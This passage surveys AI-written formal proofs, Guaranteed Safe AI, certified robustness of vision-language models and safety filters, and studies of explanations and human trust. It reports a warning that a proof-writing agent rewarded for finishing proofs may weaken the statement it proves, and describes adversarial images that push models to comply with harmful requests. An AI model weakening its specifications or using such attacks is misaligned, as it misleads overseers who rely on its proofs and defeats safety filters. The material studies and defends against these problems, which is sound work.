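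Since then, models have moved on to larger programs. In February 2026, an agent wrote 7,800 lines of proof in four days (*Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs*, 2026). Later that year, Claude Opus 4.7 took under 30 minutes to write an interpreter for 47 instructions of the RISC-V processor design, with proofs in Rocq and no human help after it received the requirements. Microsoft is verifying SymCrypt, its core cryptographic library, in Lean, and a SymCrypt team member quoted by the Lean project (2026) says they verify code faster than they can write it. None of these projects gives a new score on the 2025 benchmark, but they are much harder than most of its tasks.

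### Proofs for the compiled code of 123 libraries

The broadest project so far is a collaboration between Anthropic and Theorem, a formal verification company. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, October 22, 2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. All the libraries belong to OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests software by running it on huge numbers of generated inputs and watching for crashes (fuzzing).

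Each fuzz test has an entry point, a short piece of code that passes arbitrary data to the library. This gave the project a ready-made source of specifications. A program converted the tests into formal statements, and Claude then had to prove them. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the statement for each of the 239 entry points is roughly

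for every input under 64 MB, the program exits normally

with no crash, memory-safety error or failed assertion (a check that the programmers wrote into the code). The number of possible inputs of this size has more than 150 million digits, so a fuzzer can try only a negligible share of them.

The proofs are about the machine instructions that a RISC-V processor would run, not the source code. Nobody has to trust the compiler, because a bug it introduced would make the proof fail. However, the proofs need a mathematical model of the processor and of the parts of Linux that the program uses.

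OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) gives the total length as about 180 million lines of Rocq, with about 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 instructions, or about 33 lines per instruction. The proofs for CompCert, a C compiler that experts verified largely by hand, are eight times as long as the compiler, according to Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025). An instruction usually does less than a line of source code, so the two ratios measure different things. The project is practical only because it doesn't require anyone to review the 180 million lines, which nobody could do.

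A proof cannot succeed if the program has a bug that violates the property, so the proof attempts also exposed bugs. OpenNET reports that Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. They included logic errors and buffer overflows, in which a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for some data. One overflow was in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files.

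"Exits normally" is a weak requirement, like "in order" for the sorting function, because a library that always returned the wrong answer could still satisfy it. The guarantee also doesn't cover larger inputs or functions that the entry points never call. Claude did prove a stronger claim, that the Linux kernel's code for the zlib compression format follows the published standard. That was possible because zlib, unlike most software, has a standard that already defines the correct output.

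The machine model is another limit. Anthropic acknowledges that most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM processors, not RISC-V, and with a different version of the standard C library. Those compiled programs consist of different instructions, so a proof about the RISC-V program does not apply to them.

### Moving to ordinary processors

Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, shows how much harder x86 binaries are to verify than RISC-V ones. The tested libraries used musl, a compact version of the standard C library, but most Linux systems use glibc. A simple program with glibc on x86 runs around ten times as many different instructions before reaching its own code as a simple one with musl on RISC-V. The function that compares two pieces of text has 316 instructions and 45 jumps in the version glibc used on the test machine, compared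 with 14 instructions and four jumps in musl's RISC-V version.

Leip's team at the security firm Zellic, working with V12, began work in mid-September 2026 and published its first results on October 30. One result is a proof about runs of an x86 program, from the moment Linux starts it until it exits. The theorem guarantees that any run reaching the program's own code ends in a specified way. The program may still crash during start-up, but the theorem limits what it can output before crashing. The proof also assumes one particular processor, a single thread, a kernel that always provides requested memory, and no outside interference.

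Researchers have also proved properties of xv6, a small teaching operating system, on a broader machine model that includes eight processors, interrupts, a disk, and power that can fail at any time. The proof again doesn't assume that the compiler is correct, but it does assume that the hardware model is accurate.

### AlphaProof Code and Signal

The Anthropic proofs show that software does not crash, but security software also has to keep information secret. In April 2026 the makers of Signal, an app that protects the messages of more than 100 million people, announced a public effort to verify its protocol and code in Lean. De Moura reports that their partners were the Beneficial AI Foundation and the organisation that develops Lean.

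Google DeepMind published its own proofs about Signal in November. In *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026), the company says that its AlphaProof Code agents wrote over three million lines of Lean to verify Signal's core cryptographic protections "down to machine instructions". Checking at that level matters because a protocol can be secure on paper while a mistake in the code exposes the key.

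EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) gives a larger figure, about 6.5 million lines, and a narrower scope. The proofs cover a small test program that sets up sessions between two people and exchanges messages, not all of Signal's library. Group chats, for instance, would need further proofs. The result is still stronger than a no-crash guarantee because it concerns what an attacker could learn or do, but it holds only for the security properties the team wrote down.

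### Bugs beneath a verified program

The checker and the software that runs the finished program also belong to the trusted base. Checkers are a manageable risk because they are small and several people can write their own. Lean has several independent checkers, called kernels, and comparing them has exposed bugs. The same approach is much harder for neural network verifiers, some of which have reported false proofs.

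Users also have to trust software that is easier to overlook, such as the tool that turns a verified program into running code. AWS uses SampCert, a verified program that adds random noise to data to protect people's privacy. A custom tool turns SampCert's Lean definitions into the code that AWS runs, so the Lean project lists that tool, instead of the Lean compiler, among the things users have to trust.

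lean-zip, a compression library with a proof in Lean, shows what such dependencies can mean in practice. One of its main theorems is

decompress(compress(data)) = data

for any data under one gigabyte. In 2026 a Claude agent spent a weekend attacking the library with a fuzzer and several memory-checking tools. In over 105 million runs, it found no memory errors in the verified code. But it did find a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program uses to manage memory. It also found a way to crash the part of the library that reads archive files, which nobody had verified.

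The proof was correct, but the theorem didn't cover the overflow because it assumes that memory always works. It didn't cover the crash either, since a user who opens an archive relies on more than the two functions in the equation. The theorem alone also doesn't require the library to make data smaller, so two functions that only copied the data would satisfy it.

### The gap between specification and intention

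This problem is easiest in mathematics, because important theorems usually have short, settled statements. In 2026, Claude wrote a 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. Anthropic could confirm automatically that the theorem's statement matched the one in Lean's main mathematical library and that the proof used only Lean's three standard axioms.

Most software has no such reference statement. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the difficult part is deciding what to prove. They work for a company that sells verification services, but they support the point with several measurements. In one study they cite, 89.5 percent of an agent's formal versions of graduate-level mathematical statements compiled, but only 60.5 percent meant the same as the original.

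One of their examples works like the empty list. Someone gave a language model the deliberately false claim that if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51. The correct value is 9 × 5 = 45. The model translated the claim into Lean but declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, and in logic anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false claim became provable.

A second gap arises when the proof is about a description of a program instead of the program itself. Researchers asked Claude for a formal model of Etcd, a database that keeps copies of its data on several machines. Claude returned essentially the textbook version of the underlying algorithm, which passed every check but had little in common with Etcd's code. Such descriptions from leading AI models scored close to 100 percent for syntax but only about 46 percent for agreement with the real software.

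Proofs about compiled code avoid the second gap, since the program in the theorem is the one that runs, but they don't address the first. Tolmach and Klaus also warn that an agent rewarded for finishing proofs has an incentive to weaken the statement it has to prove. The user therefore still has to trust the model unless someone else writes or reviews the specification. Review by another language model is not a full solution, because in one study that Tolmach and Klaus cite, such models missed a quarter of the faulty specifications.

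Some faults in a specification are easy to find. Its author can try a few wrong outputs and check whether the specification accepts them, as in the sorting table. Bursuc and colleagues hide unit tests from the model and run them on the finished program. These tests could catch a wrong output, such as an empty list, that the proof allowed.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

Some researchers want to extend this approach from software to AI systems that act in the world. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose three components:

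- a *world model*, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world
- a *safety specification*, which defines the acceptable effects
- a *verifier*, which produces a proof that the system meets the specification if the world model is right.

The proof may be about a probability, for example that the chance of harm is below one in a million. The library proofs have the same structure, and their "world" is a RISC-V processor and Linux. For the car approaching an obstacle, the world model would include the brakes, and the specification would limit the probability of a crash.

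If the AI system is too large to verify, it might instead write a small controller or a plan, along with a proof. The surrounding software would check the proof and carry out only plans that pass. Max Tegmark, who also worked on the vericoding benchmark, co-wrote the paper, as did Wing, who had earlier doubted that every desirable property can be defined formally.

The hard part is the world model, because nobody has a written description of a human body or a society like the one engineers follow when they design a processor. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that proofs concern symbols, and that strong guarantees about the physical world would need far better models and measurements than anyone has. For a machine that makes DNA to order, "never make a sequence on this list" is easy to specify and prove, but "never make anything that could start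 an epidemic" would require predicting what an unfamiliar sequence does inside a living person. Social harms add another difficulty, since people disagree about what counts as manipulation or unfair treatment even when they agree on the facts.

Dalrymple and colleagues accept that building world models and specifications is a major research problem, but they propose several ways to address it. A specification can cover a particular task or rule out a particular kind of disaster without capturing everything people value. It can also be cautious, forbidding some harmless actions to be sure of excluding the dangerous ones. The world model can be incomplete as long as it allows for what it leaves out, for example by giving a range of possible outcomes instead of a single prediction. AI could help write both in a form that experts can inspect. While the system runs, a monitor could compare the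 world with the model's predictions and switch the system to a safe fallback if they diverge.

These replies work best where a fallback exists and the danger develops slowly enough to notice. They suit a robot arm, which can stop, better than a virus or a persuasive message, which nobody can recall. Caution also limits usefulness, because a specification that forbids every action with uncertain effects would forbid most useful ones.

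The probability in such a guarantee holds only if the world model is right. Suppose a proof shows that the chance of harm is below one in a million, but there is a 1 percent chance that the world model is wrong in some important way. Without knowing what happens in that case, a user can conclude only that the chance of harm is below about 1 percent. A better proof would hardly change this figure, but it could fall greatly with better evidence for the world model, which has to come from experiments and experience.

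Dalrymple and colleagues argue that a written world model lets other people examine and challenge its assumptions, whereas passing a safety test leaves most assumptions unstated. This is a good argument for using the method on power grids, medical devices and other systems that engineers already model in detail. The argument is much weaker for a general-purpose assistant, because its effects depend mostly on what people do with its answers.

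## Explaining and certifying vision-language models

### Two kinds of model

A proof about a program starts from a specification, but nobody has a formula for which arrays of pixels show a truck. Researchers who want guarantees about models that process images therefore usually prove narrower claims, and what they can prove depends on what the model outputs.

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, matches images with text. One encoder turns an image into an embedding, another turns a caption into an embedding of the same length, and the score for the pair is their cosine similarity,

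cos(a, b) = a·b / (‖a‖‖b‖).

The cosine similarity of two embeddings is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. To turn CLIP into a classifier, a user writes one caption per class, such as "an image of a truck", and picks the caption with the highest similarity to the image. This is called zero-shot classification because it needs no labelled examples of the classes. *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models* (Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues, 2024) reports that this method correctly classified 98.79 percent of test images from ten classes. ResNet18, an ordinary image classifier with a final layer trained on those classes, scored 96.73 percent.

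When CLIP is used to pick a caption from a fixed list, it is a classifier and can have the same robustness guarantees as any other. In LLaVA and similar models, a language model takes the output of an image encoder together with the words of the prompt and generates an answer. A robustness guarantee for LLaVA first requires a rule for deciding which of its many possible answers count as the same.

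### Explaining an answer about an image

A heat map colours each part of an image by its effect on the output. For CLIP, a program can cover one square of a photograph at a time and record how far a caption's score falls. Suppose a photograph of a truck on a road scores 0.30 for "a truck" and 0.27 for "a car", and covering the road lowers these scores to 0.28 and 0.22. A map of the truck score would show the road as supporting "a truck", but the truck's lead has grown from 0.03 to 0.06, so the road was helping "a car" more. A map of the lead therefore explains the choice better than a map of one score. For a model that writes text, the program can measure the log-probability of the answer instead, as it would for a text-only prompt.

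Shapley's formula can also split the credit between the image and the words. Suppose a content filter flags a post only when given both, so its output is 0 for either part alone and 1 for the two together. Each part gets 0.5. Another filter might add 0.5 for a suspicious image and 0.5 for suspicious text. It would give the same split, although it never relates the image to the words. We can distinguish the two filters from their outputs for each part alone, but not from these attributions.

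Vision-language models that generate text can also explain their answers in words, but as with a chain of thought, the explanation may not reflect how the model reached its answer. Testers can check this directly by editing the image. If a model writes that a car should stop because the light is red, a tester can change the light to green and see whether the answer and the reason both change.

Heat maps show where the evidence is in an image, but not whether it is a wheel's colour or its shape, since both occupy the same pixels. CLIP offers a way to name the evidence. To find a direction for the concept "metallic", a program embeds captions such as "a photo of a metallic object" and averages the embeddings. The cosine between this direction and an image's embedding measures how strongly the concept is present in the image.

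Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, use these directions to erase concepts by changing the embedding until their strengths are zero. They then look for minimal sets of concepts that are enough to keep a label, or whose removal changes it. In one example, the label remained "deer" after they erased every concept except "forest", which suggests that the classifier relied on the background.

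These explanations have a weaker guarantee than the abductive explanations described earlier. A set of concepts is sufficient only if the model's label stays the same whichever other concepts are present, and the vocabulary of 150 concepts used for zero-shot CLIP allows about 10^45 combinations. Canizales and colleagues test only the combination in which all the other concepts are erased. They assume that once the model gives its original answer, restoring more concepts never changes it, and they support this with experiments. The assumption could fail for a model that answers "ship" for water alone, "plane" for water and wings, and "ship" again when a mast is added. The single test would then wrongly accept {water} as sufficient.

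The explanations also depend on the erasure method. For cars that ResNet18 labelled correctly, the same search found an average of 548 minimal sufficient sets per image with one method and 92 with another. Because 548 explanations are too many to read for one image, Canizales and colleagues report the sets that recur most often across images with the same outcome, and a few short sets covered most of the images.

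### Testing whether an answer used the image

These explanations are of little use if the model ignored the image. A language model can say that a banana is yellow without using the image at all. A tester can check for this by asking the same question with the image removed or swapped for another, then comparing the answers. A swap is often more informative than a blank image, which may be unlike anything in the training data, especially if the new image has a different correct answer, such as a green banana. A changed answer shows that the answer depended on the image, but an unchanged one is weaker evidence that the model ignored it, because both images may support the same answer.

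*Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests LLaVA-Guard, a safety filter for posts that combine an image and text. The test cases are 400 memes, selected from a collection of hateful memes, that the filter judged unsafe as a whole but safe when either the image or the text was removed. Only 7.5 percent of 1,680 examples in another safety benchmark met the same conditions.

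On about 100 of the memes, hiding a random half of the words and image patches cut the average rate of "unsafe" verdicts from 100 to 12 percent. The filter was instructed to answer "safe" whenever the intent was ambiguous, which may explain some of the drop.

An attack on the image is like an image swap in which an opponent chooses the replacement. In *Feature-Space Smoothing* (Xia, Ding and colleagues, 2026), LLaVA-1.5 answered 54 of 100 science questions correctly with the original images and 22 to 31 with subtly altered ones, depending on the attack. Since only the images changed, at least 23 of the correct answers depended on them. But the attacks target the image encoder, so the result shows that an image can change the answer without showing that the model normally reads the answer from the image.

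### Smoothing a CLIP classifier

Once the user has chosen a fixed list of captions, randomised smoothing can certify zero-shot CLIP like any other classifier, by taking a majority vote over noisy copies of the image. The captions are part of the classifier, so the certificate holds only for that list. Adding "an image of a bus" could change the vote, although a program that had stored the embeddings of the noisy copies could recount it without running the image encoder again.

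Xia and colleagues certify the embedding itself, so that one analysis can serve several tasks. Their smoothed encoder outputs the average embedding of many noisy copies. Let S be (1 + m)/2, where m is the average cosine between the embedding of a noisy copy and that of the original image. If someone moves the image by a distance of at most ε, the cosine between the smoothed embedding and the original one is at least

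2Φ(Φ⁻¹(S) − ε/σ) − 1

provided that ε/σ is below Φ⁻¹(S). For m = 0.8 and σ = 0.5, S is 0.9, and a move of 0.3 leaves the cosine above 0.5.

How far the embedding can safely turn depends on the captions. If the best caption scores a, another scores b, and the cosine between the two captions is ρ, the best one stays ahead as long as the cosine with the original embedding exceeds

γ = √(1 − (a − b)² / (2(1 − ρ))).

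With a = 0.8, b = 0 and ρ = 0.6, γ is about 0.45, and the encoder in the example gets a certified radius of 0.34. Two captions with nearly the same meaning might have ρ = 0.98 and scores 0.02 apart, in which case γ is 0.995 and the same encoder gets no certificate.

Xia and colleagues tested three encoders with 10,000 noisy copies per image. They left the encoders unchanged but added one network that removes noise before the encoder and another that corrects the embedding afterwards. The table gives results for σ = 0.5. Each radius is the average distance within which the cosine stays above 0.5. The last two columns give the share of images that are labelled correctly and are certain to keep that label under any move of 0.5.

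| Encoder | Radius, encoder alone | Radius with added networks | Certified, embedding method | Certified, ordinary smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.101 | 0.455 | 72.6% | 73.3% |
| SigLIP 2 | 0.134 | 0.514 | 81.3% | 80.9% |
| EVA-CLIP | 0.009 | 0.363 | 71.3% | 71.0% |

The classification results come from 2,500 photographs in 50 classes and use a final layer trained on those classes, so they are not zero-shot. In a zero-shot test, SigLIP 2 had to pick the right caption for each photograph from a list with many similar captions. With σ = 0.25, it was right 67.7 percent of the time without noise, but only 27.3 percent of the images had a correct answer certified for moves of 0.125, and 16 percent for moves of 0.5.

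A strict certificate also has to allow for sampling error in S. With 10,000 samples, a standard bound gives 99.9 percent confidence that S is at most 0.019 below the measured average. Allowing for this error would reduce the radius in the example from 0.34 to about 0.29.

The encoder's guarantee does not cover the text that LLaVA writes. Xia and colleagues tested that text only with attacks, averaging only eight noisy copies. Smoothing helped a great deal. Under one attack, the share of acceptable captions from LLaVA-1.5 fell from 92 to 1 percent without smoothing, but only to 63 percent with it. These attacks could change every pixel value by up to 16 steps on the 0–255 scale. For an image with 150,528 values, that can add up to a distance of about 24, far beyond any radius in the table.

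### Voting on written answers

Free text makes voting difficult because two answers can agree without sharing a word. LLaVA might write "a truck on a road" for one noisy copy and "a lorry driving down the street" for the next. In *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025) use a second language model as a judge to group the answers:

1. Keep the prompt fixed and make n noisy copies of the image.
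2. Generate an answer for each copy.
3. Ask the judge whether the answer means the same as an earlier one. If it does, add a vote to that answer's group. If not, start a new group.
4. Return the first answer in the largest group, and compute the radius from that group's share of the votes.

For a robot with a short list of commands, each command is a group. For content moderation, the judge sorts answers into two groups, harmful and harmless.

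The judge makes mistakes, so the share of votes it reports may differ from the true share. Seferis and colleagues assume that there are only two groups and that the judge errs with the same probability ε in both directions. If the true share is p, the reported share is

q = p(1 − ε) + (1 − p)ε, so p = (q − ε)/(1 − 2ε).

With q = 0.9 and ε = 0.05, p is about 0.94. Whenever q is above 0.5 and ε is below 0.5, p is at least as large as q. A user can therefore compute the radius from q without knowing ε, and the judge's mistakes can only make the certified radius smaller.

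That conclusion fails if the judge errs more in one direction than the other. Suppose 60 percent of the answers are harmful, and a judge recognises every harmless answer but misses 30 percent of the harmful ones. It labels 58 percent of the answers harmless, so the method certifies a harmless majority when only 40 percent are harmless. Grouping answers by meaning can also be inconsistent. A judge might equate "a brown dog" with both "a dog" and "a brown animal", but not equate those two with each other, so the groups could depend on which answer came first.

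Every vote requires a complete answer, which makes the number of samples important. Seferis and colleagues estimate that n samples give, on average, a fraction

1 − 1.64z/√n

of the radius that unlimited samples would give, if the largest group usually gets at least 70 percent of the votes. For 99.9 percent confidence, z is 3.29, and the fraction is 46 percent for 100 samples, 83 percent for 1,000 and 95 percent for 10,000.

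They tested this on LLaVA 1.6 with σ = 0.5, using requests that the model should refuse, such as instructions for robbing a bank. Earlier work had shown that an altered image can make a model comply with such a request even if the image is unrelated to the request. Using 100 samples gave about half the radius that 10,000 samples gave. Running 100 samples took 2.8 seconds on four graphics processors, compared with 38 seconds for 1,000. One request got no certificate because the model mostly complied with it when the image was noisy.

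The experiments used only the harmful and harmless groups, so they did not test grouping by meaning. As with the smoothed loan network, the certificate covers only the majority verdict. If 70 percent of the noisy copies lead to a refusal, an answer picked at random from all the copies would still be harmful 30 percent of the time.

### Changing the image and the text together

The method of Seferis and colleagues holds the prompt fixed, but an attacker can usually change both the image and the prompt. Separate certificates for the image and the text do not cover simultaneous changes, because each holds only if the other input is unchanged. Delattre and colleagues derive a joint certificate for a safety filter. They add Gaussian noise to the image and, in the part of the text where an attacker could add words, replace each token with a random one with probability 0.25.

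The worst case, as in ordinary smoothing, is a filter that is consistent with the votes and returns "safe" on the noisy copies that the attack makes relatively more likely. For an image and text together, the increase in likelihood is the product of the increases for each. Moderate increases in both can therefore matter as much as a sharp increase in one, and separate limits for the image and text would not account for this.

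A majority vote cannot give a guarantee against even one added token. The token survives the noise 75 percent of the time, and in the worst case the filter returns "safe" whenever the token is present. The chance of an "unsafe" verdict is then at most about 25 percent, or 0.25^d for d added tokens. Delattre and colleagues therefore flag a post if the probability of an "unsafe" verdict exceeds 0.000046. Since 0.25^7 is about 0.000061 and 0.25^8 is about 0.000015, the guarantee covers at most seven added tokens.

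This low threshold also explains the large image radii in their results. With σ = 1, a filter that answers "unsafe" on half the noisy copies gets an image radius of 3.9, whereas a majority vote would give it zero. But such a low threshold risks false alarms, because the rule would flag a harmless post if the filter answered "unsafe" on one noisy copy in 10,000.

On about 100 memes for which at least one method gave a certificate, the joint method certified an average image radius of 3.76 with one added token, compared with 3.99 for smoothing the image alone. It covered an average of 3.07 added tokens, compared with 3.26 for smoothing the text alone. With five or more added tokens, almost no meme had a certificate. The method did worse when an attacker could replace any word, covering 0.33 tokens on average, because changing "love" to "hate" can change a meme's meaning. A full analysis took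 about 500 seconds per meme on one graphics processor. The certificates cover only "unsafe" verdicts, so they do not protect a harmless post from an attacker who wants the filter to block it.

### Specifications written in concepts

CLIP can also help to state properties of a different vision network. Mangal and colleagues write specifications such as

if the network predicts "truck", then wheels > ears

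where ">" means that the first concept is stronger in the image than the second. To measure strength in ResNet18, they train a linear map that turns its embeddings into CLIP embeddings, and compare the result with CLIP's directions for "wheels" and "ears".

A solver then searches for a counterexample, an embedding that the network labels "truck" but in which ears are at least as strong as wheels. The final layer and the map are both linear, and comparing the two cosines is also linear because both are divided by the length of the image's embedding, which cancels out. Each search took at most a few seconds. The proof starts from the embedding, so it does not need to include the rest of ResNet18 or CLIP's image encoder.

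The difficult part is choosing which embeddings to cover. Mangal and colleagues used boxes that span the values observed in sets of images, such as all images the network labels "truck". Such a box also contains many points that no image produces, and the solver often found violations there. Smaller boxes had smaller violations. Every property held in three of the boxes, but each of those contained a single embedding, so each proof was equivalent to testing one input.

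Even a proof over a large box would only establish a property of CLIP's directions, which may not match the concepts they are named after. If the direction for "wheels" actually responded to roads, the solver could prove the property for a network that recognises trucks by the road beneath them. Mangal and colleagues therefore checked on labelled photographs that the expected comparisons usually held, and tried to prove only those that held for over 95 percent of the training images. The proofs still assume that the concept model is accurate, and the evidence for this is statistical.

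The map adds another source of error. In one case, ResNet18 misclassified a plane as a ship. CLIP classified the photograph correctly, but it also classified ResNet18's translated embedding as "ship". The map may have lost information, or it may have correctly conveyed ResNet18's error. Either way, the concept strengths did not describe what was in the picture.

### Large but natural changes of scene

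The radii in this section are small compared with everyday changes to an image. Darkening all 150,528 values of an image by 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, as a passing cloud might, moves it a distance of about 39, while none of the average radii above exceeds 4. Photographing the truck from behind, or in snow, changes the image even more.

Smoothing can cover some large changes if a formula describes them, and Seferis and colleagues cite earlier work on geometric changes. But no formula generates every photograph of a street in the rain, and Mangal and colleagues call describing realistic images mathematically an unsolved problem. A developer could define the possible scenes with a graphics program, but the proof would then cover only what that program can draw. For real rain, the developer has to test the model on photographs, which gives at most a statistical guarantee for the conditions in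 which they were taken.

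## What users and regulators do with explanations and proofs

### When an explanation justifies less checking

*How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI* (Ferrario and Loi, 2022) treats trust as reliance with little or no monitoring, as when someone leaves a colleague to do a job with little checking. In this account, an explanation increases justified trust only if it justifies the belief that the system is trustworthy and that belief causes the person to monitor the system less. An explanation that reassures a doctor has not increased trust in this sense if the doctor still checks every diagnosis as carefully as before.

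Ferrario and Loi argue that explanations do not contribute to users' trust in an AI. A doctor can judge a diagnostic model's reliability by comparing its diagnoses with their own, without any explanation of how it works. Reading an explanation for every patient is also a form of monitoring, so a doctor who needs to do it does not yet trust the model.

The patient's position differs because the patient relies on the doctor and the model together. If explanations help the doctor catch the model's mistakes, the pair becomes more reliable, and the patient has a better reason not to check the pair's work. Ferrario and Loi use this to explain the apparent paradox that the public can trust AI only if it trusts the users of AI not to trust AI completely. The argument depends on whether explanations help people catch mistakes, which experiments can test.

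### Effects on trust and on performance

Most experiments have used the easier measure of whether people say they trust the system. Atf and Lewis (2025) combined 90 studies in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* and found a correlation of about 0.20 between explainability and trust, so differences in explainability account for only about 4 percent of the variation in trust. They call the correlation moderate in the abstract, but it is weak by the paper's own scale.

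The results also vary between studies much more than chance would explain. The reported variance implies that the true correlation could be anywhere from almost zero to nearly 0.4, depending on the setting. A correlation does not show that the explanations caused the trust, because people who like a system may rate it as both easier to understand and more trustworthy.

People can also trust a system because of who made it. Atf and Lewis describe a project in Vienna that gave residents a detailed account of how an app calculated their carbon footprints. The residents appreciated the detail, but they trusted the app largely because they knew that researchers, not a company, had made it.

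Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined 33 studies of classification tasks, such as deciding whether a review is positive or negative, to see whether people made better decisions. People who received AI advice with explanations did 0.52 standard deviations better than people with no help, but only 0.09 standard deviations better than people who received the same kind of advice without explanations. If test scores typically differed by 10 percentage points from person to person, the explanations would add less than one point.

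Even this small benefit may be an overestimate, since it was 0.28 in the studies with the highest risk of bias and 0.05 in those with the lowest, where it was not statistically significant. Feature attributions, examples and counterfactuals did not differ significantly. Haag's results therefore suggest that most of the improvement comes from the advice itself. Larger effects are still possible in particular settings, since the studies again differed considerably.

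### Why more trust can mean worse reliance

A user's judgement can get worse without the average score showing it. Suppose a model gives yes-or-no advice on 100 cases and is right in 80. The table shows a user who trusts the model more after seeing explanations.

| | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without explanations | 60 of 80 | 10 of 20 | 70 |
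| With explanations | 72 of 80 | 18 of 20 | 74 |

The user's trust and accuracy have both gone up, but because of the explanations, the user can no longer tell right advice from wrong and now follows 90 percent of each. If the model's accuracy later fell to 50 percent and the user kept the same habits, the user would decide correctly 50 percent of the time with explanations and 62.5 percent of the time without them.

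Many researchers now ask people to decide before they see a model's advice and again afterwards. Raees and Papangelis describe two rates that researchers can calculate from these decisions: how often people who start with the wrong answer switch to correct advice, and how often people who start with the right answer keep it when the advice is wrong. An explanation that merely makes the model more persuasive would raise the first rate and lower the second.

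Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 studies and list feature-based and example-based explanations among the methods that had no effect on appropriate reliance. The methods they list as helpful include "cognitive forcing", which makes people think before they accept advice. Twenty of the studies used participants without relevant expertise, and seven used a simulated AI system, so the results may not apply to professionals who use real systems.

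### When explanations made wrong advice more convincing

Explanations can make people worse at rejecting an AI system's mistakes. *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) cites two studies that found this. In one, by Bansal and colleagues, participants either answered reasoning questions from the American law school entrance exam or judged whether book and beer reviews were positive, with advice from an AI system about as accurate as they were.

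Some participants saw only the system's answer and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation. For the exam questions, this was a written argument, and for the reviews, it was highlighted words. Some explanations supported only the system's preferred answer, while others covered its two most likely answers.

The system's advice improved people's decisions, but adding explanations did not improve them further. The explanations made participants more likely to accept the system's answer whether it was right or wrong. In the other study, people chose insulin doses for simulated patients with type 1 diabetes, and explanations using either rules or examples also persuaded them to follow incorrect advice.

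The exam questions are particularly relevant to language models because their explanations were fluent prose. People wrote them, so they were at least as readable as a model's reasoning, yet they did not help participants reject wrong answers. A language model can produce a written argument for any answer, and that argument may leave out what determined the answer. A reader who judges the argument by how well it reads has little protection against a wrong answer or such an omission.

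### When explanations made people more careful

Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, used explanations to argue against the advice. They ran one experiment with laypeople answering school science questions and another with doctors diagnosing synthetic patients. Each person worked through 30 problems in the same way:

1. The participant chose an answer.
2. A simulated AI system gave its own answer and its confidence, and the participant could switch.
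3. The participant learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the system from 0 to 10.

In the doctors' experiment, the system was correct about 71 percent of the time. The doctors were correct 74 percent of the time without it, so accepting every recommendation would not have improved their accuracy.

Srinivasan and Thomason first measured how trust affected the doctors' decisions. The doctors accepted 26 percent of the system's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8 percent when it was lower. They rejected 68 percent of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low, compared with 40 percent when it was higher. Higher trust is therefore a poor measure of success, because it led the doctors to accept more wrong diagnoses even as they rejected fewer correct ones.

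The system then adapted to each person's last trust rating. It gave reasons for its recommendation when trust was low, and reasons why the recommendation might be wrong (a counter-explanation) when trust was high. In the best cases, inappropriate reliance fell by 38 percent and accuracy improved by 20 percent. Forcing people to pause before deciding also reduced over-reliance, but not under-reliance.

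These results come from groups of only 30 laypeople or 20 doctors per condition. Participants also learned the correct answer immediately after each problem, which doctors seldom do in practice. The system also needs a measure of how much the user trusts it. Srinivasan and Thomason could not estimate this accurately from people's behaviour, so users of a working system would have to keep reporting it.

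### The cost of checking

The two experiments differed in how much work it took to find a mistake. In the study by Bansal and colleagues, highlighted words could show why a review seemed positive, but a participant still had to read the rest of the review to check whether anything outweighed them. Accepting the advice took much less work. A counter-explanation gives the doctor a possible objection to judge, so the doctor doesn't have to think of one.

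Raees and Papangelis explain that people weigh the effort of checking against what they expect to gain. Someone is more likely to check an AI system's advice about an email to their boss than its opinion on whether a tweet is positive. An explanation is most likely to help when it makes checking easy and the decision is important enough to justify the effort. A line drawn through a maze lets anyone see whether the proposed route crosses a wall, but ten attribution scores do not give a loan officer a similar way to check whether an applicant will repay.

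This also suggests why the type of explanation made no clear difference in Haag's analysis. The same counterfactual could be easy to check in one task and useless in another. But Haag did not measure how much effort checking took, so this remains a hypothesis.

### What clinicians do with explanations

The evidence is mixed on whether doctors use explanations better than crowd workers do, although doctors can compare them with medical knowledge. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust in AI* (Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues, 2024) covers ten studies of practising clinicians. Explanations increased trust in five, had no effect in three, and could either increase or reduce it in the other two. Every study had at least a moderate risk of bias.

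A study of 223 doctors reading chest X-rays shows why trust can be the wrong outcome to measure. Some doctors received advice with marks on the image showing the relevant area. Doctors who were not radiologists made more accurate diagnoses with the marks, while radiologists did not benefit significantly. Neither group became more confident in its diagnoses, so an experiment that measured only confidence would have missed the improvement. According to the study's title, the benefit came from correct advice, so the study doesn't show that the marks would help a doctor notice incorrect advice.

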